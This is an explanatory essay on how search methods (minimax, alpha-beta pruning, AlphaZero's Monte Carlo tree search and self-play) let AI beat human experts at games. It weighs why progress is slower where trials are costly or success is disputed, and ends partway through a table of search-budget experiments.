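# Search and expert performance: why AI search surpasses human experts in games and slows where trials are costly

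## What search is and what the claim says

In artificial intelligence, search means generating many candidate actions or designs, working out or testing where each one leads, and keeping the best. Programs that rely on it have beaten the best human players of chess, Go and poker. Robotics, medicine and business have proved harder. A common explanation is that a computer can play out a game quickly and exactly, and nobody disputes who won. If that is right, progress should slow wherever an attempt takes a long time or people cannot agree on whether it succeeded. The explanation is plausible, but it combines several claims, and some could be true while others are false.

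### One position, followed to the end

The game of Nim is small enough to search by hand. Two players take turns removing matches from piles. On each turn a player takes one or more matches from a single pile, and whoever takes the last match of all wins. Suppose one pile holds one match, another holds two, and Ann is to move against Ben. She has three legal moves:

- She takes the single match. Ben takes both remaining matches and wins.
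- She takes both matches from the larger pile. Ben takes the one that is left and wins.
- She takes one match from the larger pile, leaving one and one. Ben has to take one of them, and Ann takes the other and wins.

So Ann should take one match from the larger pile. Each line she followed is a trial, meaning one candidate followed to a result. To run a trial, she needed a simulator, which gives the next state for a given state and action (here, the rules of Nim), and a checker, which measures how good a result is (here, by who took the last match).

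Nim also has a shortcut. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) describes it. If the pile sizes are written in binary, one above another, and every column has an even number of ones, the player about to move is in a losing position. Two piles of one put two ones in the same column, so Ben was in a losing position. A player who knows this rule can pick Ann's move without following any line of play to the end. Such a rule, which proposes actions directly from the current state, is called a policy. In recent game programs, the policy is usually a trained neural network.

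Nobody knows such a rule for chess, and following every line to the end is hopeless. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 10<sup>3</sup> possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives 10<sup>120</sup>. By Shannon's arithmetic, a machine that worked through one variation every microsecond would need more than 10<sup>90</sup> years for its first move. He proposed stopping after a few moves and judging the position reached. That judgement is a value estimate, a prediction of the final outcome from a state that nobody has played out. His rough version for chess gives a position $P$ the score

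$$f(P) = \sum_k w_k\,(n_k - n_k'),$$

where $n_k$ is the number of White's pieces of kind $k$, $n_k'$ is the number of Black's, and $w_k$ is what one such piece is worth: 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or a knight and 1 for a pawn. The king counts 200, more than everything else combined, so that checkmate outweighs any gain of material. Further terms penalise weak pawns and reward mobility.

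The machine then works backwards. In Shannon's illustration White has three moves and Black has three replies to each, which makes nine final positions, each with a score. Black will choose the reply with the lowest score, so White's three moves turn out to be worth +1, −7 and −6, and White plays the one worth +1. In symbols, White picks the move $M_i$ that achieves

$$\max_i \min_j f(M_{ij}M_iP),$$

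where $M_{ij}$ is Black's reply.

The search now depends on the accuracy of the estimate. Halfway through an exchange of queens, for example, a piece count puts White a queen ahead, but Black recaptures on the next move and the lead disappears. Shannon therefore wanted the machine to evaluate only quiet positions. He also wanted it to skip pointless moves, which is the role of a policy. Search still depends on good evaluation. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) tested general search procedures against specialised engines in ten board and card games, and concluded that search improves on whatever evaluation knowledge a program has but cannot make up for knowledge it lacks.

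### Three uses of the word

Ann's search served one decision, and she could forget it once she had moved. In self-play, a program uses trials to train. It plays an enormous number of games against copies of itself and adjusts its policy and value estimate towards whatever won. The resulting network can play well without looking ahead. A program can easily combine the two uses. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) reports the strength of Ataraxos, a program for a game with hidden information, when it plays straight from its trained network and when it also looks ahead. Ataraxos gets stronger as it looks further ahead and simulates more continuations, but each move also takes longer.

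People also use "search" for trying out designs or hypotheses, where there may be no opponent and no next move. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei gives the example of AlphaEvolve, a Google system he describes as a clever form of guess-and-check. One typical problem is to find the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of unit size. A machine that finds a better packing has succeeded even if it learned nothing that carries over to another problem. Only the best trial counts, and the thousands of failed ones use only computing time.

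Writers slide between these senses. The introduction to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang*, an episode about rebuilding AlphaGo, lists search alongside self-play and learning from experience, so there the word covers look-ahead only. The difference matters because the evidence does not bear on all three uses alike:

| Kind of evidence | Use of search it mainly concerns |
|---|---|
| Theory of game trees; experiments that give a game program more or less search | Look-ahead, with some results on training |
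| Matches against champions | Look-ahead and self-play together |
| Faulty simulators and checkers | Look-ahead and training; for checkers, also the choice among finished candidates |
| Mathematics and programming | Trying out candidate proofs and programs, then training on those that pass |
| Robots and cars | Generating experience for training |
| Laboratories; AI research itself | Testing designs and hypotheses |
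| Studies of human experts | Look-ahead, as the thing experts do little of |

### Experts, and what it takes to beat them

A chess master seems to examine far fewer positions than Shannon's machine. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked masters to think aloud over a position, and in the case Shannon reproduces, the master considered 16 variations, none longer than four and a half moves, and 44 positions in total. An unselective machine looking three moves ahead for each side would evaluate about a billion positions. Shannon thought that the master knows hundreds or perhaps thousands of standard situations, sees that the position resembles one of them, and calculates only the variations this resemblance suggests. *DeepMind's AlphaZero and The Real World* (Stein, 2018) cites the case of D.H., who rose from weak amateur to leading Canadian master over nine years without analysing positions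 any more extensively than before.

Beginners, like experts, calculate little. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied how more than 1,000 people reasoned about 121 board games, nearly all new to them. When people judged from the rules alone who was likely to win, the model that best matched their answers looked one move ahead and simulated about six games. It accounted for 81% of the variation in their judgements, against 60% for Monte Carlo tree search, the sampling method behind the AlphaGo family, which examined almost 10,000 times as many positions. Much of what beginners lack must therefore be the master's stock of knowledge.

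A program counts as superhuman at a task if it is reliably better than the best human experts under stated conditions, such as the time allowed per move. A lucky win is not enough. Edgar Allan Poe overlooked this distinction when he wrote about a supposed chess automaton of his day. He assumed that a machine that always wins is as easy to build as one that sometimes wins, which Shannon called a non sequitur. The term applies to each task separately. The blog Windows on Theory observes, for example, that a $10 calculator is better at arithmetic than anyone alive.

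For games, the usual yardstick is the Elo rating, a scale of playing strength on which differences predict results. If one player leads another by $d$ points, the expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

$$E = \frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}.$$

A player with a 100-point rating lead is expected to score about 64% of the points, and one with a 400-point lead about 91%. Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists* puts a beginner at chess around 1000, a strong club player at 1800, Magnus Carlsen's human record at 2882, and the best programs above 3600. Taken at face value, the gap between Carlsen's record and the best programs gives the program at least 98% of the points, but this is only a rough guide because engines earn their ratings against other engines. A high rating also doesn't mean perfect play. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2024) studies how far a leading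 Go program falls short of perfection, using endgame puzzles that a solver can solve exactly.

### The claim, taken apart

Shannon chose chess because its moves and its goal are "sharply defined", and he hoped it would open the way to other problems, from designing electrical filters to orchestrating a melody. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and its successor AlphaZero then learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone. Researchers soon questioned how much these results showed. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018), the computer scientist Pedro Domingos called games "a very, very unusual thing". Chelsea Finn, who worked on robot arms, said all these results came from settings "where you can perfectly simulate the world",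 and Yoshua Bengio stressed that a learned model of a complex reality falls far short of a true one. François Chollet objected that humans are not very good at games, so beating them proves less than it seems to. Stein pointed out that AlphaZero can predict exactly what the board will look like after a move, whereas a robot in an unfamiliar building has no map of the walls.

These doubts, put together, make a claim with four parts:

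1. Trials are cheap, so a program can run millions of them.
2. The simulator is exact, so what works in a trial works in earnest.
3. The checker is decisive, so a better candidate gets a better mark.
4. Where those three conditions hold, enough trials overtake expertise.

The conditions are independent. A robot simulation can quickly produce results that don't match what happens in the real world, where testing is slower. Wei gives the example of the diet "Eat only bison and broccoli", which takes a moment to propose and years to test. Loop time is the time from proposing a candidate to learning how it did, and for this diet it outweighs every other factor.

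The table below shows how well four tasks meet the three conditions. A formal proof, in the second row, is written in a language that lets a computer check each step.

| Task | Cheap trials? | Exact simulator? | Decisive checker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Yes | Yes, the rules | Yes, the rules |
| Formal proof | Usually | Yes, the rules of logic | Yes, though a person must judge whether the formal statement means what it should |
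| Robot grasp | In simulation yes, on a real arm no | No, touch and friction are hard to model | Mostly: the arm holds the object or drops it |
| Business strategy | No, months or years | No, nobody can simulate the rivals and customers | No, luck and rivals blur the result |

Business strategy meets none of the conditions, so slow progress there cannot show which missing condition is responsible. The robot grasp is more informative because its checker is sound, and the obstacles are the simulator and the cost of real attempts. Finn's example was screwing on a bottle cap, where simulated physics misses the details of contact and the arm needs real practice. Software has a different problem. A computer can run a candidate program quickly and exactly, but *The Verification Horizon* argues that every checker for code is a proxy for what the user wanted, and that training against the proxy widens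 the gap between the two.

Wei's "verifier's law" includes a version of the fourth and boldest part, that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. By "easy to verify" he means that people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, scores closely track quality, and solutions can be ranked by how good they are. The condition "possible to solve" makes the claim harder to refute, since a defender could always say that an unsolved problem had no solution within reach. But Wei also predicts that any solvable problem with all five properties will be solved within a few years.

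Chess shows how much the claim depends on the word "enough". In 1950 the game already had exact rules and an undisputed result, and electronic trials took very little time by any human standard, yet no computer beat the world champion in a match for another 47 years. Shannon estimated that, even on optimistic assumptions, a machine of his design would need more than 16 minutes per move and would still play weakly. StarCraft II, a video game of war between hidden armies, can be run exactly on a computer and always has a winner, but in 2018 Quanta Magazine still reported it as beyond AI. Favourable conditions therefore do not determine when search will surpass human experts, or how much of its success comes from better value estimates.

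### A weak version and a strong one

The weak version of the claim is that search is slower outside games. Cotra debates this in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* with Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist. He holds that AI systems will often have to learn from their failures inside real organisations doing real tasks, and that this limits the pace of progress. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* gives the example of Waymo's self-driving cars, whose development began about 20 years ago. Narayanan adds that progress depends on how much harm an error does as well as how hard data is to get. He thinks research assistants work better than shopping agents partly because a poor draft does less harm than a wrong purchase.

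He also says that strong transfer from games to open-ended tasks, or convincing simulations of the world, would count against him. *SearchGym* (2026) provides a small piece of such evidence. It reports that web-research agents trained entirely in an offline simulation carried their skill over to the live web, where they needed 37.3% fewer queries on complex tasks. This counts against the weak version for web research, but much less so for kitchens or customers, because text is the easiest part of the world for a computer to imitate.

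The weak version could be true even if machines eventually surpass every human expert. It describes a general pattern, so one fast advance would not refute it. The strong version is that search cannot exceed experts at all outside games. A single system that reliably beats the best specialists at a task with slow trials or a disputed measure of success would refute it.

Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor come close to the strong version for two skills. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a summary of their essay of the same name, Velikov reports their prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform teams of people using AI at forecasting and persuasion. They think games are misleading because speed rarely matters as much elsewhere. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, expects both predictions to prove false. But people using AI are harder to outperform than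 people alone, so Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about the teams even if AI outperforms unaided experts.

The claim is also harder to apply to business, because running a company well means having an edge over other companies. Narayanan asks how an AI could have that edge if every rival can use a copy of it. Cotra grants that the standard would keep rising, but replies that people running companies without AI advice might no longer be able to compete. For the strong version of the claim, her reply seems better, since a chess engine has no edge over its own copy either, yet both copies beat Carlsen.

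## Theory: how looking ahead improves play and what a trial costs

### Minimax and alpha-beta pruning

Shannon's method of scoring the final positions and working backwards is called minimax. If every position offers $w$ moves and the program looks $d$ half-moves ahead (a half-move is one move by one side), it has to score $w^d$ final positions. With 35 moves per position, a usual figure for chess and a little above Shannon's 30, looking 12 half-moves ahead means scoring $35^{12}$ positions, or about $3.4 \times 10^{18}$. At 200 million positions a second, that takes about 535 years.

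Most of this work cannot affect the answer, and alpha-beta pruning is a way to skip it. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) demonstrates the method on a tree with four final positions. White chooses between moves A and B, and Black then has two replies to each. The program keeps two numbers as it searches. Alpha is the score White is already guaranteed, and beta is the highest score Black will allow White in the branch being examined.

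1. The program begins with A. Black's first reply leads to a score of 3, so A is worth at most 3 to White, and beta drops to 3.
2. Black's second reply leads to a 6. Black would rather allow 3, so A is worth exactly 3. White can now count on that much, and alpha rises to 3.
3. The program turns to B, where Black's first reply leads to a 2. B is therefore worth at most 2, which is less than White already has.
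4. The program drops B without scoring Black's other reply. If that reply led to 100, Black would not play it, and if it led to −50, B would only be worse.

The program has found the same value as minimax, 3, from three scores instead of four. The saving grows with depth, and the reason lies in what a proof of the value has to contain. To show that White can get at least 3, the program needs only one good move for White in each position, though it has to deal with every reply by Black. To show that White can get no more than 3, it needs only one good reply for Black to each of White's moves. Either way, the tree branches on every other half-move instead of on all of them. The two halves of the proof share one final position, so the smallest tree that settles the value has

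$$w^{\lceil d/2\rceil}+w^{\lfloor d/2\rfloor}-1$$

final positions, where the brackets round $d/2$ up and down. Plaat's little tree gives 2 + 2 − 1 = 3. For 12 half-moves of chess the formula gives about $2 \times 35^6$, or 3.7 billion, and the machine that needed 535 years now needs 18 seconds.

Alpha-beta at best halves the exponent, so the work still grows exponentially with depth. Every two additional half-moves multiply the work by 35, so looking 14 half-moves ahead takes about 11 minutes and looking 16 ahead takes more than six hours. At 24 half-moves, the search time is back to about a thousand years. In the same time, alpha-beta can look at most twice as far ahead as plain minimax.

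Even this saving depends on trying the best move first. Suppose the program had started with B, and the reply it skipped leads to a 5. It would score B's replies as 2 and 5, give B a value of 2, and then find 3 and 6 under A. Both are better than 2, so it could prune nothing. With the worst ordering throughout, alpha-beta examines as many positions as minimax. Programs therefore need a policy, meaning a way to make a decent guess at the best move before searching. Chess programs traditionally use simple policies, such as trying captures first or using a shallow search to order the moves for a deeper one. Plaat reports that in strong programs the first move tried is the best one in more than 90% of positions.

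Minimax also tends to favor moves that the program has overestimated, and neither speed nor pruning fixes this. Suppose all 35 moves in a position are equally good, and the program's estimate of each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of one pawn. Minimax takes the highest estimate, which will on average be about two pawns too high. Repeating this at successive levels can magnify the errors until a deeper search gives a worse answer than a shallow one, which researchers call search pathology. Plaat says it rarely happens in practice, but it matters more when the estimates come from a neural network, whose occasional errors can be large.

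### One pass through AlphaZero's search

Monte Carlo tree search grows its tree one position at a time and puts most of its effort into the lines that look promising. *The Second Type of Uncertainty in Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2020) describes four steps in each pass of the classic version. The program follows the tree to its edge, adds a new position, plays on from there with quick and perhaps random moves to get a rough result, and uses that result to update its averages along the path. AlphaGo Zero, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues present in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, skips the quick moves. Its single neural network takes a position and gives a probability for each move, along with a value estimate that replaces the rough result. AlphaZero applies the same search to chess and shogi.

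At every position inside the tree, the program picks the next move by a rule known as PUCT, which *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020) credits to Rosin's work of 2011:

$$a^*=\arg\max_a\left[\,Q(s,a)+c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}\,\right].$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $s$ is the position, $a$ is a candidate move, and $a^*$ is the move the program follows on this pass.
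- $N(s,a)$ is the number of earlier passes that took move $a$ from $s$. The sum over $b$ adds up the passes for all the moves from $s$.
- $Q(s,a)$ is the average value that those passes found, on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, as seen by the player whose turn it is.
- $P(s,a)$ is the probability that the network gave to move $a$ before any search.
- $c$ is a constant that sets how much weight goes to exploration. In AlphaZero it grows with the number of passes, but so slowly that 800 passes add only about 0.04.

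The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second favours moves with a high probability from the network but few passes, and it shrinks as a move gets more passes.

Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, describes a typical case. The network's favourite move wins a pawn, but it allows a dangerous reply that the network has missed. To put invented numbers on this, suppose the network gives the pawn capture a probability of 60%, a quiet move 30% and a third move 10%. Braun's program uses $c = 1.5$. After 16 passes, the search might look like this:

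| Move | $P$ | $N$ | $Q$ | Score under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn capture | 0.60 | 11 | +0.10 | 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.40 |
| Quiet move | 0.30 | 4 | +0.15 | 0.15 + 0.36 = 0.51 |
| Third move | 0.10 | 1 | −0.20 | −0.20 + 0.30 = 0.10 |

The quiet move has the highest score, so the seventeenth pass takes it. In the next position, the same rule picks the opponent's reply, using values from the opponent's side. The pass continues this way until it reaches a position outside the tree, where the program runs the network once. The program stores the move probabilities for later passes and carries the value estimate back up the path, reversing its sign at each half-move because what is good for one side is bad for the other. If the estimate is +0.40 for our side, the quiet move now has 5 passes and an average of (4 × 0.15 + 0.40)/5 = 0.20. If the game had ended at the new position, the program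 would have used the value set by the rules instead of running the network.

The average moves towards the minimax value, which assumes that the opponent chooses the best reply, because the rule gives that reply more and more passes. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, argue that averaging also helps because the network's errors tend to cancel over a large part of the tree, whereas alpha-beta carries the biggest errors to the top. They offer this as an explanation for why tree search worked with a neural network in chess, where earlier Monte Carlo programs had been much weaker than alpha-beta programs.

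### Why the visit counts improve on the network's guess

When the passes run out, the program turns its visit counts into probabilities. A move that received 700 of 800 passes gets 87.5%. These probabilities usually favour much stronger moves than the network's own, but it isn't obvious why counting visits should produce a good policy. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, found an explanation. They showed that the counts closely track the policy $\bar\pi$ that solves

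$$\bar\pi=\arg\max_{y}\Big[\sum_a Q(s,a)\,y(a)-\lambda_N\,\mathrm{KL}(P,y)\Big],\qquad \lambda_N=\frac{c\sqrt{N}}{|A|+N}.$$

Here $y$ is any way of dividing 100% probability among the legal moves, $|A|$ is the number of those moves and $N$ is the number of passes so far. The sum is the expected value of a move chosen with the probabilities in $y$. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $y$ is from the network's probabilities $P$, and it is zero when the two are equal. So $\bar\pi$ is a compromise between choosing the moves with the highest values and staying close to $P$. The weight on staying close, $\lambda_N$, shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$.

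The selection rule arrives at this compromise without solving any equation. It always gives the next pass to the move with the highest score, and the extra pass lowers that move's exploration term, so the scores drift together. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) points out that $\bar\pi$ is essentially the policy at which all the scores are equal. If $\alpha$ is that common score, then

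$$\bar\pi(a)=\frac{\lambda_N\,P(s,a)}{\alpha-Q(s,a)}.$$

In the invented example, suppose later passes find the dangerous reply. The capture's average falls to −0.10, while the quiet move stays at +0.20 and the third move at −0.20. If these values held throughout, the formula would give the following policies:

| | Pawn capture | Quiet move | Third move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 60% | 30% | 10% |
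| 25 passes | 37% | 58% | 5% |
| 100 passes | 24% | 73% | 3% |
| 800 passes | 10% | 89% | 1% |

The result depends on having enough passes for the number of moves. If $\bar\pi$ stayed fixed during the search, the gap between it and the actual visit shares (with one extra visit added to each move) would be at most $(|A|-1)/(|A|+N)$ for any move. With 35 legal moves, that bound is about 4 percentage points after 800 passes but about 57 after 25, which guarantees almost nothing. Grill and colleagues describe two problems with such short searches. The program cannot raise its rating of a move that never receives a pass, however good the move is, and a strong line found late needs many more passes before the counts reflect it. They replaced the counts with $\bar\pi$, and their version did better than AlphaZero's, especially with few passes.

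This helps only if the averages $Q$ are a better guide to good moves than the network's guess. The general argument that choosing moves by such averages improves play is older than AlphaZero and applies to any player, however weak. Suppose we know exactly how often the player goes on to win after each possible move. If it chooses the move with the highest win rate and then plays on as before, it will win at least as often as it would have with its original choice. This is true in every position, so the player will also do at least as well if it chooses every move this way. We can then measure the improved player's win rates and repeat the step.

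Silver and Barreto (2022), in *Simulation-based search*, call the measuring step policy evaluation and the changing step policy improvement, and treat AlphaZero as a method that alternates between them. For a finite problem, this alternation approaches the best possible policy if the program keeps returning to every state and action forever, but no program will visit every chess position. The proof also assumes that the program can correct one position without affecting the others, whereas training a neural network on one position changes its outputs for many others. The theory therefore explains why repeated search and learning tends to improve play, but it doesn't predict how fast a particular program will improve or whether it will surpass the best humans.

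### How the network learns from the search

Unlike Ann in her game of Nim, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero keep the results of their searches. At each move of a self-play game, the program stores the position $s$ and the searched policy $\pi$. When the game ends, it adds the result $z$, from the viewpoint of the player whose turn it was: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. It then adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce

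$$\ell=(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi_a\log p_a+k\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $v$ is the network's value estimate and $p_a$ its probability for move $a$. The first term pulls the value estimate towards the actual result, and the second pulls the network's probabilities towards the searched ones. The last term, with a small constant $k$, discourages extreme parameters.

After training on many positions like the one in the example, the network might give the quiet move 80% straight away. The next search then doesn't need hundreds of passes to find the flaw in the pawn capture. It can use them to explore what follows the quiet move, and may find something the last search was too short to reach. The network then trains on that too. But search still made a large difference at the end of AlphaGo Zero's training, when the program was rated 5,185 Elo with look-ahead and 3,055 without it.

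A program that learned from results alone would learn slowly. If it loses a 40-move game, all 40 moves get the same blame, though 39 of them may have been good, and it can tell the good moves from the bad only after a great many games. A searched policy is much more specific because it compares the alternatives within one position, and a 40-move game yields about 80 of them, counting both sides, but only one result. Producing these policies takes a lot of computation. Braun's program played 3.25 million games with an estimated 100 billion passes, or roughly 31,000 passes per game. He also describes a trade-off in how long any such program should search. Very short searches mostly repeat the network's guess, so the network learns little from them, while very long ones leave time for too few games.

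The searched policy still depends on the network's own value estimates, and if these are wrong, the search can strongly favour a bad move. The result $z$ provides an independent check because it comes from the rules of the game and not from the network. To avoid playing the same few openings forever, the program adds random noise to the network's probabilities at the start of each search and, in training, chooses moves in proportion to their visit counts.

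Silver, Hubert and colleagues gave AlphaZero 800 passes per move and had it play 44 million training games of chess in nine hours, on 5,000 specialised chips. If a game lasts about 80 half-moves, that makes about $2.8 \times 10^{12}$ passes, or nearly 90 million a second. The program began each pass by returning to exactly the same position, often hundreds of times for a single move. AlphaZero can do this because its programmers gave it the exact rules. A robot arm that tried 800 grasps before choosing one, at a minute each, would need more than 13 hours, and somebody would have to put the objects back exactly where they had been after every attempt.

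### What a year of trials buys

The table below compares four sources of trials over a year of uninterrupted work. A 96-well plate is a laboratory tray with 96 small hollows, each of which can hold one test.

| Source of trials | Trials in a year | Tenfold increases above one trial | Time to match the computer's year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer, 200 million a second | 6.3 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 15.8 | 1 year |
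| Robot arm, one grasp a minute | about 500,000 | 5.7 | 12 billion years |
| Laboratory, one plate a week | about 5,000 | 3.7 | 1.3 trillion years |
| Clinical trial lasting two years | half of one | none | 13 quadrillion years |

How much these differences matter depends on how much extra trials help. Suppose, for illustration, that every tenfold increase in trials brings the same gain. The robot arm then achieves 36% of the computer's gain in a year, and the laboratory 23%, although the computer runs 12 billion trials for each grasp and more than a trillion for each well. The clinical trial gains nothing in the first year because it has not finished. On this assumption, slow trials are a smaller handicap than the raw counts suggest. A thousand robot arms would add three tenfold increases, for a total of 8.7, or 55% of the computer's total. But nobody could close the gap by waiting, because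 ten years of work yields only one more tenfold increase than one year, and a single arm is ten short of the computer.

The assumption has some basis for minimax. Searching ten times as many positions deepens the search by about 0.65 of a half-move without pruning and 1.3 half-moves with perfect pruning, regardless of how deep the search already is. Only experiments can show whether each extra half-move adds the same playing strength.

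The assumption is too generous for blind guessing. If the quality of random designs follows a bell curve, the best of 10 will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 will be 2.51, the best of 1,000 will be 3.24 and the best of 10,000 will be 3.85. Each tenfold increase adds less improvement than the one before. A method that uses each result to choose the next candidate can do better than guessing.

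Trials also differ in how much information they provide. In their chess match, AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish, an alpha-beta program with a handmade value estimate, examined 70 million. Stockfish lost without winning a game, even though it examined almost 900 times as many positions. Silver and colleagues attribute this to AlphaZero's network, which let it concentrate on far fewer variations. A clinical trial, with all its patients and measurements, likewise provides more information than a single chess position.

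The yearly totals also don't show the effect of loop time. A drug company that could afford to run a thousand two-year trials side by side would average 500 a year, but in ten years it would get only five rounds in which one batch's results could shape the next. The laboratory with its weekly plate gets 52 rounds in a single year, though it may have spent much less. AlphaZero's selection rule uses the result of each pass to choose the next, apart from a few that run at the same time. Running trials in parallel makes up for slowness when the candidates are independent of one another. It helps much less when nobody would think of a good candidate before seeing how the last one failed, which I expect happens more often in drug design than in bin-picking.

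### Does the growth of possibilities cap any intelligence?

A computer a million times faster than the one in the chess calculation would look only about four half-moves further ahead without pruning, and about eight with it. Figures like these have led some people to think that no intelligence, however great, could do much better than ours on hard problems. Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, quotes versions of the argument from Ramez Naam and Nathan Myhrvold, and reconstructs it from five premises:

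1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent faces belong to classes that computer scientists regard as hard, such as finding the shortest route through many cities.
2. Nobody can solve problems in these classes except when they are small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger problems than the others can.
4. Solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.

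If all five premises hold, even a much more intelligent machine would change little. Gwern thinks each is doubtful or false. The classes in the first premise describe how much computation it takes to find an exact answer in the worst case. People with a practical problem rarely need an exact answer or a guarantee for the worst case. In the route problem, the number of possible tours grows very rapidly as cities are added, yet programs have found the exact shortest tour for as many as 85,900 cities. For a world tour of 1,904,711 cities, by 2007 they had found a route within 0.0474% of the shortest possible. Better algorithms can also reduce the computation needed. Alpha-beta is a modest example, since it returns the same answer as minimax after examining about the square root of the number of positions minimax examines.

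Gwern's strongest argument against Myhrvold uses Myhrvold's own examples. Myhrvold argues that some mathematics is too complex for computers, but he also cites chess and Go as games that machines already play at superhuman level. By the standards of complexity theory, Go is at least as hard as many of the problems that computers supposedly can't solve. No program plays it perfectly, but a program only has to play better than people, who face the same explosion of possibilities with slower hardware. Gwern quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who similarly says that machines would need only "imperfect heuristics" that are better than our own.

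Gwern argues against the fourth and fifth premises by showing that small advantages add up. Suppose one player makes a fatal mistake on 2% of moves and another on 1%. Over 40 moves, the first avoids a fatal mistake in 45% of games and the second in 67%. Gwern's own example is a match between Magnus Carlsen at his peak rating of 2882 and the chess engine Komodo at 3358. The Elo formula gives Komodo an expected score of 94% per game. If we treat that as its chance of winning and ignore draws, Komodo wins 99.8% of five-game matches. That 476-point gap is large, but smaller advantages also add up. A player who wins 55% of games wins about 82% of 100-game matches.

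This seems enough to defeat the claim that combinatorial growth caps any intelligence near the human level. It is weaker evidence that search will succeed at a given task. Gwern is right that any one of his objections, if correct, destroys the argument, but the conclusion could still be true for another reason. The successes with long routes also relied on quick and certain checking, because anyone can add up the length of a tour. A person who tries an approximate treatment for a disease can't quickly find out how close it is to the best possible one.

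Gwern adds that a powerful agent can always use more resources, and that faster hardware and well-written code can bring gains of several orders of magnitude. That is a good answer when the obstacle is computation. When the obstacle is a patient's recovery or the growth of a cell culture, more computers can help choose the candidates but can't shorten the wait, and Gwern doesn't claim they can. He concludes that we can learn little from complexity classes about what humans or machines can do, and that setting a limit would require a far more detailed analysis, including how much an agent learns from each piece of data and what other resources it can obtain.

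## Experiments on game programs given more or less search

The estimate of how much a year of trials improves performance was based on the assumption that every tenfold increase in trials brings the same gain. For games, researchers can test this by changing only how much a program searches and playing matches. More search nearly always makes the program stronger, but the gain from each tenfold increase varies widely, and in chess it gets much smaller as the search gets longer.

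### Chess engines against copies of themselves

Ken Thompson ran the first well-known matches of this kind with Belle, a chess machine he and Joe Condon built at Bell Laboratories. According to the Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge*, Belle had special circuits for generating moves and scoring boards, and by 1980 it could examine 160,000 positions a second. Thompson played copies of Belle against each other, with one looking a half-move further ahead than the other. The copy that looked three half-moves ahead won 4 points out of 20 against the copy that looked four ahead. The copy that looked four ahead won 5½ out of 20 against one that looked five ahead. By the Elo formula, the extra half-move was worth about 240 rating points in the first match and 170 in the second.

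With only 20 games, a score of 4 is compatible with a true difference of anything from about 60 to 420 points, if we ignore draws. When Arsenault and Heinz (1999) discussed a similar experiment in a newsgroup, Arsenault asked how many games each depth would need for a statistically significant result. Thompson's second experiment was larger, pairing every depth from four to nine half-moves with every other, again for 20 games per pairing. The usual estimate at the time was 100 points for each doubling of speed, or about 250 for each extra half-move. The two figures agree if looking one half-move further takes about 5.5 times as much work, or roughly two and a half doublings. Thompson found that the gains fell below this rate once Belle's rating passed 2000.

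He could not tell how far the decline would go, because deeper searches took too long. In 2005 he recalled estimating that a machine looking 12 or 13 half-moves ahead could compete for the world title, and he called the estimate a rough one. Later engines were fast enough to extend the curve. A 2013 experiment with Houdini 3, a leading engine at the time, doubled the number of positions it could examine per move eleven times. These are six of the eleven steps:

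| Positions per move | Gain from the doubling |
|---|---|
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 303 points |
| 8,000 to 16,000 | 237 |
| 32,000 to 64,000 | 179 |
| 128,000 to 256,000 | 136 |
| 512,000 to 1,024,000 | 115 |
| 2,048,000 to 4,096,000 | 79 |

The copy with twice as much search would score about 85% at the bottom of the range and about 61% at the top. The first tenfold increase in search added about 890 points and the last about 330. In a later test with Stockfish 8 on much faster hardware, doubling the thinking time added only 14 points, but the test's 100 games were too few to distinguish that gain from zero.

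Gains per half-move are hard to compare across generations of engines. One reply in jack512's forum thread *Computer Chess Strength* puts the gain from an extra half-move closer to 50 points for modern programs. They skip far more of the tree, so searching an extra half-move takes less computation but also lets more mistakes through. Gains per doubling or tenfold increase in computation are a better measure.

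Another weakness of matches between copies is that they might overstate how much extra search helps against a different kind of program. Both copies evaluate positions in the same way, so the one that searches deeper finds most of what the other finds and a little more.

### One small network at five search budgets

Braun avoided this problem by testing his network against Stockfish 13, a different program. His small network, with 6.32 million adjustable numbers, learned chess through 2.5 days of self-play on eight consumer graphics cards rented for $43.20. He then stopped training it and varied the number of passes it could make through its search tree before each move. At each setting, it played 100 games against each of two versions of Stockfish, which could examine only a fixed number of positions. The ratings below come from the opponent against which the network scored closer to 50%.

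| Passes per move | Stockfish's positions per move | Network's score | Rating (95% range) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 44% | 1,658 (1,608–1,710) | |
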